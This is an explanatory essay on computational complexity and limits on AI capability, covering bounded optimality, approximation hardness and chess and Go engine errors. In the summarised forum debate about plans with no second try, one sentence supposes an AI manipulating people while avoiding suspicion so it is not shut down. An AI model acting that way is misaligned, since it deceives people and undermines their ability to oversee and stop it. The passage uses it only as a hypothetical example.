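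These instances are easy for their size because they have a lot of structure. An agent can also exploit structure by specialising. A program that sorts n arbitrary items by comparing them in pairs needs around n log n steps, but one that sorts only whole numbers in a limited range needs about n. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, may be intractable for an arbitrary protein, but a comment in the forum thread *tofly's shortform* points out that the difficulty depends largely on the protein being arbitrary. Proteins in living things are not arbitrary, since they have to fold reliably to be of any use.

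Randomness helps too. If a method misses the answer half the time and each run is independent, the chance that 50 runs all miss it is less than one in a quadrillion, so a hardware fault is more likely.

Finally, an agent can change the problem. If a warehouse robot navigates worse than a person, it can follow barcodes on the floor. A delivery firm that cannot find the best route to 200 front doors can deliver to parcel lockers in 20 places instead.

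These successes are only limited evidence that real-world problems are easy to solve. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, note that the hardest instances of several NP-complete problems, including routing and SAT, lie in a narrow range of certain parameters. But little is known about where everyday problems fall, and many of the real-world instances researchers have examined were very complex.

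### How much further a better agent gets

Naam's argument is strongest when an agent has to search blindly. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more parts. But if the time grows as n², the same computer can handle a problem 1,000 times as large. Even exponential growth can be slow. If each extra part adds 1% to the time, the faster computer can handle almost 1,400 more parts.

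Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, such as how long each step takes, and this is where people and computers differ most. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, argues that if P differs from NP, the limit presumably applies to brains as well as computers, so it doesn't show how the two differ. He adds that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

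An experiment by Bossaerts and colleagues shows how soon people reach their limit on the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard. Participants saw 10 to 12 items, each with a value and a weight, and had five minutes to pick the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. A simple rule is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first. The researchers graded each instance by how many items a standard algorithm has to fix before this rule can fill in the rest correctly. About 77% of participants found the best set when the rule worked by itself, but only about 7% did when the algorithm had to fix four items first.

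One example in the paper has ten items and a weight limit of 265. The simple rule gives a total value of 322, while the best set has only three items and is worth 375. A computer can find the best set by checking all 1,024 sets. At a billion sets per second, checking every set takes about a second for 30 items and 18 minutes for 40. So even a program this crude can solve problems well beyond the size at which most people fail, long before exponential growth makes it too slow. An agent can therefore do much better than humans on a problem that is intractable for both.

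### Do small advantages stay small?

Even if a machine is only slightly better at some task, the reward may be disproportionately large, especially in a competition. Gwern gives the example of shipping companies, whose profit margins are a few percent of revenue. A company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals.

Small advantages can also add up. By 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Treating that as a 94% chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. (This ignores draws, which are common in chess, so the exact figure is too neat, but a longer contest does favour the stronger player.)

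A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, which has about 760 million. Each additional neuron probably brought a smaller gain than the last, but humans still went to the moon and drove many other species to extinction. An AI can also be useful without outperforming people. Training a top Go player takes 15 years or more, but copying a Go program takes moments, so a company could run millions of human-level systems.

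None of this shows that a small advantage always matters. For instance, extra intelligence doesn't help against a careful player in tic-tac-toe. Gwern concludes that complexity classes are too general to settle the question. Deriving a limit requires working out how computation translates into performance on real tasks, and how that performance translates into economic or military power.

### When approximation is intractable too

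We cannot dismiss every hardness result by saying that a real agent would approximate. Many theories of the mind assume that people reason by updating probabilities, which is intractable in general. Cognitive scientists who defend these theories reply that the brain computes only approximate answers. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij criticise this reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*.

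Suppose a doctor is considering 30 conditions, and the patient could have any combination of them. There are about a billion combinations, and the doctor wants the most probable one given the symptoms. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or finding one whose probability is at least some fixed value, such as 10%.

Programs that approximate such answers often run fast and do well in practice, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. For example, if the network of connections between conditions and symptoms is simple enough, a program can efficiently find even the exact answer. Restricting the inputs makes the problem easier, and settling for an approximate answer may help little beyond that.

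The same is true of delivery routes. On an ordinary map, a detour through a third town is never shorter than the direct way, and this alone lets a fast program guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the best. For an arbitrary table of distances, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within any fixed percentage of the best unless P equals NP. So the success with almost two million cities does not show that every hard problem has good approximations. To find good approximations, an agent needs a world with enough structure, and it has to find that structure.

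*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three theories in which evolution has equipped us with good rules of thumb. It proves that finding a suitable set of such mental tools is itself intractable in general, so the theories only move the difficulty from the brain to evolution. This is a good objection to treating evolution as an explanation in itself, but it does not show that evolution failed to find good rules for the environments that animals actually met.

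The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* goes further and conjectures that designing a generally intelligent program is intractable. On this view, evolution succeeded only through enormous luck, and humans would have to copy the hard part from the brain. Commenters replied that a problem that is hard in the limit can still be manageable at the size that matters. The author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the conjecture was true. Without reverse-engineering a brain, developers have since trained language models that discover new algorithms. This is strong evidence against the prediction that humans would have to copy the brain, but not against the idea that the best program of a given length is hard to find.

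### Problems that are hard in typical cases

Cryptography is the clearest case where an agent cannot avoid hardness by looking for easy instances. Cipher designers try to make almost every key hard to find, not just the worst one. Approximation does not help either, since a nearly correct key is normally useless. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

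An attacker who finds a flaw in a cipher does not have to try every key, and nobody has proved that the common ciphers are free of them. A proof that P differs from NP would not rule out such flaws, because it would concern only the hardest instances.

Even if a cipher is perfect, an attacker may be able to read the message without solving the hard problem behind it. Gwern lists some of the methods that leaked documents attribute to the US National Security Agency, including intercepting computers in the mail to add hardware bugs, stealing keys and tapping private cables. The difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often one of the least important factors in a system's security.

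### Is "ideal utility maximisation is intractable" a practical limit?

In *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), Max H claimed that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or humans. Statements such as "ideal utility maximisation is computationally intractable" are about a general, abstract problem that is provably hard. People care about particular tasks, such as building tiny machines out of molecules, and somebody has to show that such a task requires solving the general problem.

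A critic in the comments answered that decision-makers face NP-hard problems all the time. For example, even a superintelligence would have to allocate its resources, and it could avoid the difficulty only by accepting a worse allocation. Max H asked why imperfect maximisation would matter.

The critic cited Bossaerts and colleagues, who argue that maximising expected utility is intractable for people and machines in many, if not most, situations. They reject the common defence that people only behave *as if* they were calculating the best choice, because an agent that always makes the choice that solves a hard problem has solved that problem, however it did so. This is a sound argument against an agent that always chooses optimally, but it doesn't limit how close to optimal an agent can get.

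Some of their figures also overstate the difficulty. Ranking all 1,024 baskets that can be made from ten goods takes at most 523,776 comparisons, one for each pair of baskets, and finding the best basket takes only 1,023. They claim that the ranking may need 102,247,563 comparisons, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed. With the 40,000 products in a supermarket, though, there are far too many baskets to compare.

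The critic's other argument was that approximations introduce errors, which build up over a long plan. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works only 36% of the time. Max H replied that trial and error can be quick and use few resources. If the agent can retry each failed step once, the plan works 95% of the time. But the critic had in mind plans that do not allow a second try. For example, if an AI arouses suspicion once while trying to manipulate people, they may shut it down.

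Max H is right that the theorems do not establish a limit on any particular task, but saying "nothing practical" goes too far, and Max H accepts that some ciphers may be unbreakable even for a superintelligence. When pressed, the critic explained that "intractable" just meant that predicting something would take far more effort than trying it out. This is the critic's best point, and it does not depend on complexity theory. An agent is uncertain how a stranger will react to a message mainly because it lacks information, and a faster algorithm would not supply it.

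### Barriers that were only conjectures

In October 2026, several of the unproved assumptions behind hardness results turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of them. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, which the method taught in algorithms classes solves in about n² steps. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which the standard methods solve in about n³ steps. After decades without much progress, researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

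Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. Myhrvold had expected that people who push the boundary of hard problems would not run out of work, at least for now.

The practical savings are tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, and it would take about 10^376 numbers to halve the steps. The new APSP algorithm saves 0.7% for a network with a million points. Alman and Vassilevska Williams add that the constant factors are enormous, so the new algorithms would be slower than the old ones at realistic sizes, but they expect the exponents can come down further.

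The refutation matters more for what it implies about other problems. Researchers had shown that many problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or APSP, and took this as a reason not to look for faster methods. Some of these problems, such as finding the second-shortest route in a network and comparing tree-shaped data like RNA structures, are equivalent to 3SUM or APSP, so they now have slightly faster algorithms too. For others, the refutation only removes the evidence that they are hard. For instance, it is an open question again whether a program can check if any three of *n* points lie on a line in much less than *n*² time.

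The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month has even less immediate use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. For counting the solutions of a problem with as many conditions as variables, the original figure was 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin reduced it to about 2^420, or 10^126, which is still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, no algorithm built in the same way can gain anything below about 2^6,000 variables, however good its constants.

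Most of the hardness results that relied on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker exponents, if the older Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, the original hypothesis ruled out any method much faster than 2^(√n) steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* shows that the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out, for example, a method that takes 2^(n^0.49) steps. Encryption is not directly affected, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone except himself and his friends, though Williams thought it might open the way to much more efficient computing (The Standard).

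P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026 (Eurasia Review). The closest recent result is the pair of proofs that VP differs from VNP. They concern the permanent, which can be calculated from a square table of numbers using only addition and multiplication. The number of operations this takes must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs do not show that it must grow exponentially, although the best known method takes about 2^n operations for a table with n rows. After the autumn's results, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off (Root.cz).

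A proof that P does not equal NP would change little for a practical agent, since programmers already assume that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. A proof that P equals NP could change a lot, but only if it came with a usable algorithm. An algorithm that took n^1000 steps would be polynomial but too slow to use. With a fast enough algorithm, an agent could find optimal delivery routes and break most of today's encryption, but planning problems that are hard for EXPTIME or NEXP would remain intractable.

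## What should an agent with limited computation aim for?

An agent that cannot compute the best action given its evidence must still choose an action, and some ways of choosing use its time and memory better than others. Since the 1950s, researchers have proposed several standards for such bounded agents. The early ones apply to single decisions, while a later one applies to the program that produces all of an agent's decisions and is the most useful for comparing machines with people.

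### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon argued that real people and firms have too little time and ability to deliberate to maximise utility. He suggested that they *satisfice*, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who can pick one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. Every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person takes it without looking at the remaining five.

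Whether satisficing is sensible depends on the aspiration level. Suppose a delivery firm needs a used van. The vans on the market are worth anything from 0 to 100 to the firm, with every value equally likely, and inspecting one costs 2. If the best van so far is worth *x*, one more inspection improves on it by (100 − *x*)²/200 on average. This equals the cost of 2 when *x* is 80, so the firm should buy the first van worth at least 80. On average, it will inspect five vans and buy one worth 90, which leaves 80 after costs. A firm that inspected 20 vans before choosing would get one worth about 95 on average, but would have only 55 left after costs.

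In this example, satisficing is the optimal policy once the cost of looking counts, and Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that the same holds for certain other problems with costly information. But Simon's work did not lead to a general account of how to design a bounded agent, as Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they did not ask whether the agent should work in a different way altogether. (Satisficing saves effort. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options, also stop short of the best, but their purpose is safety.)

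### The value of computation

I. J. Good, who had described the ultraintelligent machine, proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". He called this *type II rationality*, to distinguish it from the ordinary type I, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. By Good's standard, an agent should think further only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra time and effort.

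Suppose option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 5 or 13, with equal chance, and some thought would reveal which. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that acts at once should take A and get 10. An agent that thinks first takes B if it turns out to be worth 13 and A otherwise, so it gets 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5 on average. The difference of 1.5 is the *value of computation*. The agent should think first if the time and computation this takes are worth less than 1.5 to it. If they are worth more, it should take A at once, even though there is a 50% chance that B is better.

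Thinking is valuable here only because it can change the choice. If B were worth either 5 or 9, the agent would take A either way, and thinking would gain nothing. Thinking is also worth less when it is unreliable. If the agent's conclusion about B is right 80% of the time, B is worth 11.4 on average when the conclusion is favourable, and the value of computation falls to 0.7. If the conclusion is right 62.5% of the time or less, thinking is worth nothing.

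Several steps of thought can be valuable together even when no single step is. Suppose instead that B's worth is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 2 or 6, and that the agent must work out each part separately. If the first part turns out to be 6, B is worth 10 on average, which is no better than A, so this step alone gains nothing. But there is a 25% chance that both parts are 6 and B is worth 12, so working out both gains 0.5 on average. An agent that judges each step by its immediate benefit would never start. To avoid this mistake, it would have to plan its thinking several steps ahead, which is intractable in general.

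### The regress objection

To follow Good's standard, an agent has to decide how long to think, and that decision takes thought too. Suppose that thinking about B lowers the agent's utility by 1 but still leaves a net gain of 0.5. If deciding whether to think lowers it by another 0.6, the agent would have done better to take A at once. The agent could first consider whether that decision is worth making, but this would lower its utility too, and so on without end.

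Russell and Subramanian add that deciding how to think is often harder than solving the original problem. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves but a vast number of ways to explore their consequences. Good suggested a fairly simple but far from optimal procedure for choosing which positions to examine.

The usual reply is that a designer or a training process can work out a good rule beforehand, such as "search deeper only if the two best moves look about equally good", so the agent does not have to settle the matter itself. The designer does this work once, while the agent may use the rule a million times. If developing the rule uses up 10,000 units of value and the rule gains 0.5 units per decision, the gains make up for the development after 20,000 decisions. Lieder and Griffiths give the same reply for people, arguing that evolution, learning and childhood development have already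 found good ways of making most of our decisions.

A simple rule will sometimes make the agent think too long or act too soon. These are errors if we judge each decision separately. But if applying any rule that avoids them would lose the agent more than it gains, no change to the agent would make it better overall. The reply to the regress is therefore to ask which program is best, rather than which decision or train of thought is best.

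### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian define the best program for a given machine as

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L(M)} V(l, M, E)

Here *M* is the machine, L(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and V(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the expected utility when *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. The bounded-optimal program is the program in L(*M*) with the highest expected utility in *E*. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, *V* is an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities.

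The classical ideal, which AIXI takes to its extreme, is the best of all policies, including those no machine could carry out. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian suggest it might take 10^50 times too long. Under tournament rules, it would lose on time. Bounded optimality accounts for this because *V* depends on what the machine does, including how long it takes.

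A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results against a given group of opponents.

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simple mail-sorting machine, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest method. But if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest method finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so the machine sorts 21% correctly. The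 5-second method sorts 25% correctly, and no combination of the three does better.

When the deadline is uncertain, it often helps to run a quick method and then a slower one, so that some answer is ready whenever the next letter arrives. In a simulation with 40 neural networks to choose from and letters arriving every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

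Limits can also change what kind of behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two unlimited players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, both will betray in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and by the same reasoning they betray in every earlier round. But a theorem stated by Abraham Neyman in 1985 shows that players with limited memory can cooperate almost throughout, and neither would gain by switching to another program within its limits. In the simplest case, a player has too little memory to count the rounds, so it cannot save its betrayal for the last one.

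### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Proving that a program is exactly the best one for a machine is difficult, and a slightly different machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard. A program *l* is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are constants *k* and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

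Here *n* measures the environment's complexity, V* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and *kM* is a version of the machine that is *k* times faster. Once environments are complex enough, the program running on a machine that is faster by a fixed factor does at least as well as any other program running on the original machine.

A designer can meet this standard without knowing how much time the agent will have, provided that the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives. The designer takes the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and has the machine run them in turn. If the deadline turns out to be 7 seconds, the machine needs to have finished the 8-second program by then. The first four programs take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine that is four times as fast. A factor of four is always enough, because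 the last program needed takes less than twice the deadline, and all the programs up to and including it take less than twice as long as it does.

The standard's weakness is that *k* can be any size. A program that needed a machine a billion times faster would still qualify, even though it would be impractical.

### Can anyone find the best program?

A best program exists for every finite machine, but it can be hard to find. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian's method takes only about *n*² × *L* steps, where *n* is the number of networks and *L* their total running time. The method is fast because each program is simply a sequence of ready-made networks. Russell and Subramanian expect that strict bounded optimality would be hard to achieve with a richer choice of programs. The computer scientist Sanmay Das argues that designing a provably bounded optimal agent will typically be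 impossible, because the design problem is itself intractable. A designer also needs to know which problems the agent will face, and it is often unclear what to assume.

The proof by Rich and colleagues about the task facing evolution supports this claim. It shows that it is NP-hard to find a mind of the kind Lieder and Griffiths describe that reaches a given average value within a given limit on resources.

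They also found that a perfect maximiser is easy to design. A short program can try every combination of actions and situations and pick the best action, but it takes far too long to run.

These results concern the worst case, so training could still find a good program in a particular case. Russell and Subramanian proved a guarantee of this kind for agents like the mail sorter. Suppose a learning process finds networks each within 0.02 of the best possible accuracy for their speed, and estimates each network's accuracy to within 0.01. The program it assembles will then very probably fall short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The estimation error counts twice because the process may overrate the sequence of networks it chooses and underrate the best one. For some kinds of rule, the number of training examples needed grows only polynomially. The guarantee depends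 on the agent's very simple structure, so it does not apply to a large neural network that has to learn how to plan as well as what to recognise.

### Do people make the best use of their brains?

Lieder and Griffiths turned bounded optimality into a method for psychology, which they call *resource-rational analysis*. The researcher describes a task and makes assumptions about which mental steps people can take and what each step costs. The next step is to derive the strategy that maximises

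E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the thinking]

and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

This method can explain some behaviour that looks irrational. Suppose a red button wins on 70% of tries and a blue one on the other 30%. Someone who always presses red wins 70% of the time. But people often press red on only about 70% of tries, which wins 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. They would behave like this if they imagined a single outcome before each try and acted on it. According to a calculation reported by Lieder and Griffiths, imagining a single outcome is the best use of a person's time if pressing a button takes no more than three times as long as imagining an outcome. Further thought is worth more when more money is at stake, and experiments have found that people then press the better button more often.

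In planning experiments, people's steps of thought matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time, but they still achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent. Many of their departures from the best strategy must therefore have hurt their performance only slightly.

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) tested whether people think longer when thinking is more valuable. They used the chess program Stockfish to analyse more than 12 million online games. In each position, they compared the move Stockfish chose when looking one move ahead with the move it chose when looking about 15 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. They measured the benefit of computation as the difference in the estimated probability of winning between the two moves, which was zero if both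 searches chose the same move.

As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, players' average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds per move in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. Players cannot know what a search will reveal, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, based on how uncertain the value of each move was. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. The study shows that players adjust their thinking time in the right direction, but not that they think for the optimal time, and it was not a controlled experiment.

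A common criticism of resource-rational analysis is that it can make any behaviour look rational. In the van example, buying the first van worth at least 60 is optimal if an inspection costs 8, and settling for 40 is optimal if an inspection costs 18. Every aspiration level is optimal for some cost, so a researcher who chooses the cost after seeing the behaviour can always find one that fits. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that the method uses different limits for different subjects, such as time for decisions and effort for language. They warn that this may lead to "just-so" theorising, and would prefer to use the limit on how much information the brain can store or transmit for every subject.

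Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this danger and recommend measuring the costs independently and testing each model on behaviour it was not designed to explain. If we know that an inspection costs 2, we can tell that a firm is making a mistake when it settles for a van worth 60. They admit that mental costs are difficult to measure, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. But some behaviour still counts as a mistake under their method. In experiments where people earn points by judging which way dots are moving, they gather more evidence before answering than the best strategy requires.

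Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, also objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from using resource rationality as a research method to claiming that people are resource-rational. The method can be useful even if the claim is false, and Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

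The agent choosing between A and B gave equal chances to two values of B, although it could have calculated the right one. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. A routing program with a complete map, for example, would have to be certain of the length of the shortest route before calculating it.

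*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the agent gives the statement. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the agent kept giving each distant digit of pi a 20% chance of being a 7. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, as they appear to be, a simple trader could make money by selling those shares over and over. An agent that meets the standard will therefore settle near 10% for digits it has not had time to compute. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is much too slow to use.

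Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory for decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. It must keep testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently and follow those whose recommendations earn as much as predicted. Such an agent learns to value a bet on distant digits of pi at its average payout. The theory also covers agents whose opponents can predict them, where assuming that an agent knows every logical fact can lead to contradictions.

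Both theories describe what an agent learns in the long run. They don't guarantee how well it will decide by a given deadline on a given machine, which is what bounded optimality measures.

### From subhuman to superhuman

A bounded-optimal agent can be very bad at its task. If a machine has time for only a few operations per chess move, its best program may do little more than play the first legal move it finds. A beginner could beat that program, even though no other program would do better on that machine.

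Anyone who infers an agent's goals from its behaviour therefore has to allow for the agent's limits. Griffiths imagines a superintelligent system that tries to work out what people want by watching them. We have not found a cure for cancer, but the system would be wrong to conclude that we do not want one. It would need to model how a rational agent behaves with much less computing power.

On a better machine, the best program can be superhuman. Chess programs that run on an ordinary laptop already beat every human. The bounded-optimal program for playing chess against people on that laptop must do at least as well as these programs, so it is superhuman too, although nobody knows which program it is.

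## How far from perfect are programs that beat every human?

Beating every human does not show how close a program comes to *perfect play*, which means always choosing a move that keeps the best result obtainable against a faultless opponent. If both sides played perfectly, every game from the normal starting position would have the same result, either a draw or a win for one particular side. But when a leading chess or Go program plays itself, each side wins some of the games, as Haque, Husna and colleagues note in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. The program must therefore be making mistakes, although the results don't show which moves were wrong. To count the mistakes, researchers need positions whose result under perfect play they already know.

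### Solved games

In a game without chance or hidden information, every position has a true result, which is the outcome if both sides play perfectly from there. A game is *weakly solved* when someone has a strategy that gets the true result from the starting position against any opponent. It is *strongly solved* when someone has a practical way to find a best move in every position that can legally arise. A weak solution can leave out positions that its own strategy would never allow.

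Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta weakly solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of work, and Hiroki Takizawa did the same for Othello in 2023. Both games are draws with perfect play. In Connect Four, solved in 1988, the first player can force a win, but only by starting in the middle column. Nobody has solved chess, or Go on a full-size board.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, similarly distinguish a *champion*, who gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against anyone, from an *expert*, who finds a best move in every legal position. They compare a champion who is not an expert to a fighter who is useless in the jungle but always manages to fight on the savanna.

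Programs can look closer to perfect than they are until somebody solves the game. When John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits, they checked two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. The programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time (recounted in Husna and Müller, *Analysing KataGo*, 2025).

### Endgame tablebases

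Chess gets simpler as pieces leave the board, so researchers can solve its endings even though they can't solve the whole game. An *endgame tablebase* lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces, assuming both sides play perfectly. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. Then it marks a position as won if the side to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can't mark any more positions, and the remaining ones are draws.

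Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece set, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* puts its size at a little over 18 terabytes, compared with about 140 for an earlier set from 2012.

There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess put part of the eight-piece set online. This part, described in Lichess' *Op1*, covers positions where a white and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file, so that neither can promote unless something is captured. These are only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. The files take up 63 tebibytes. One of the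 files confirms that Black had only one drawing move in a famous ending between Karpov and Kasparov in 1984, which analysts had needed about thirty years to establish.

The complete set of eight-piece tables is still a long way off, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces. By May 2026, de Man had written a program that could produce the set on ordinary hardware, and had made two of its 2,520 tables (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, where he posts as syzygy). One of them, four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours, but the largest tables without pawns are about 48 times bigger. The whole set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and de Man doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030.

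### Chess engines against the tablebases

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Such programs learn by playing against themselves. For any position, a neural network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then explores possible continuations, focusing on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. Each *simulation* follows one line of play and evaluates the position at its end. The program can also play without search, by choosing the move with the highest probability.

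Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on all the non-trivial positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it changed the true result, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. They used a strong network and a weak one from early in training, each with and without a search of 400 simulations:

| Ending | Positions | Weak network | Weak, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
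|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| One pawn each | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

The strong network with search made no mistakes in endings with three pieces, but in the ending with one pawn each, it made a mistake in about one position in 11,000. Search and training can partly replace each other. For example, in the ending with queen against rook, the weak network with search did slightly better than the strong network without it.

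A little search can also lead a program to choose a worse move. In one position with a pawn each, the strong network gave the highest probability to a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The program settled on the winning move after about 2,700 simulations. Zhou and Riis describe a more serious failure in a game between Leela and Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela missed it even after searching more than a million positions. A traditional chess program, which checks the possible replies more systematically, would typically find such a mate almost at once.

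The tablebase measure is lenient in one respect. A player in a won position could move a rook back and forth forever without making a single mistake, because every move keeps the win available. (In a real game, the opponent could claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

The error rates are also averages that count every legal position equally, however rarely it comes up in play. With queen against rook, Leela's strong network with search made a mistake in 46 positions, or about one in 34,000. An opponent who could choose the position would choose one of those 46. A program can therefore be very strong on average and still make a simple blunder in some positions.

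The follow-up study *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added Stockfish and a sample of five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of the mistakes would look strange to a human player. With queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish made mistakes in only 0.26% of won positions, but in 87% of those mistakes the pawn was under attack, and people rarely miss the chance to take it.

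These figures are weak evidence of how Stockfish plays at full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to an Elo rating of 2,850 to make them comparable, while Stockfish 14 was rated 3,555 on a 2021 list of engines. Stockfish also has a small, fast network designed for use inside a deep search. In the four-piece endings where both programs could search up to 400 positions, most of the mistakes disappeared.

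### KataGo against an exact solver

Tablebases don't work for Go, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But late in some games, safe stones divide the board into separate areas. An exact solver can then solve each area separately and combine the results using combinatorial game theory, even if the full solution is more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller used a solver of this kind to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They started with 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search, and in 74% with a search of 100 simulations. On 126 generally easier positions from perfectly played endings, it was right 94% of the time without search and 98% with it.

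One mistake is enough to lose a game by half a point, so even rare mistakes lead to losses. When KataGo played out the easier positions against the solver, using 500 simulations per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of them.

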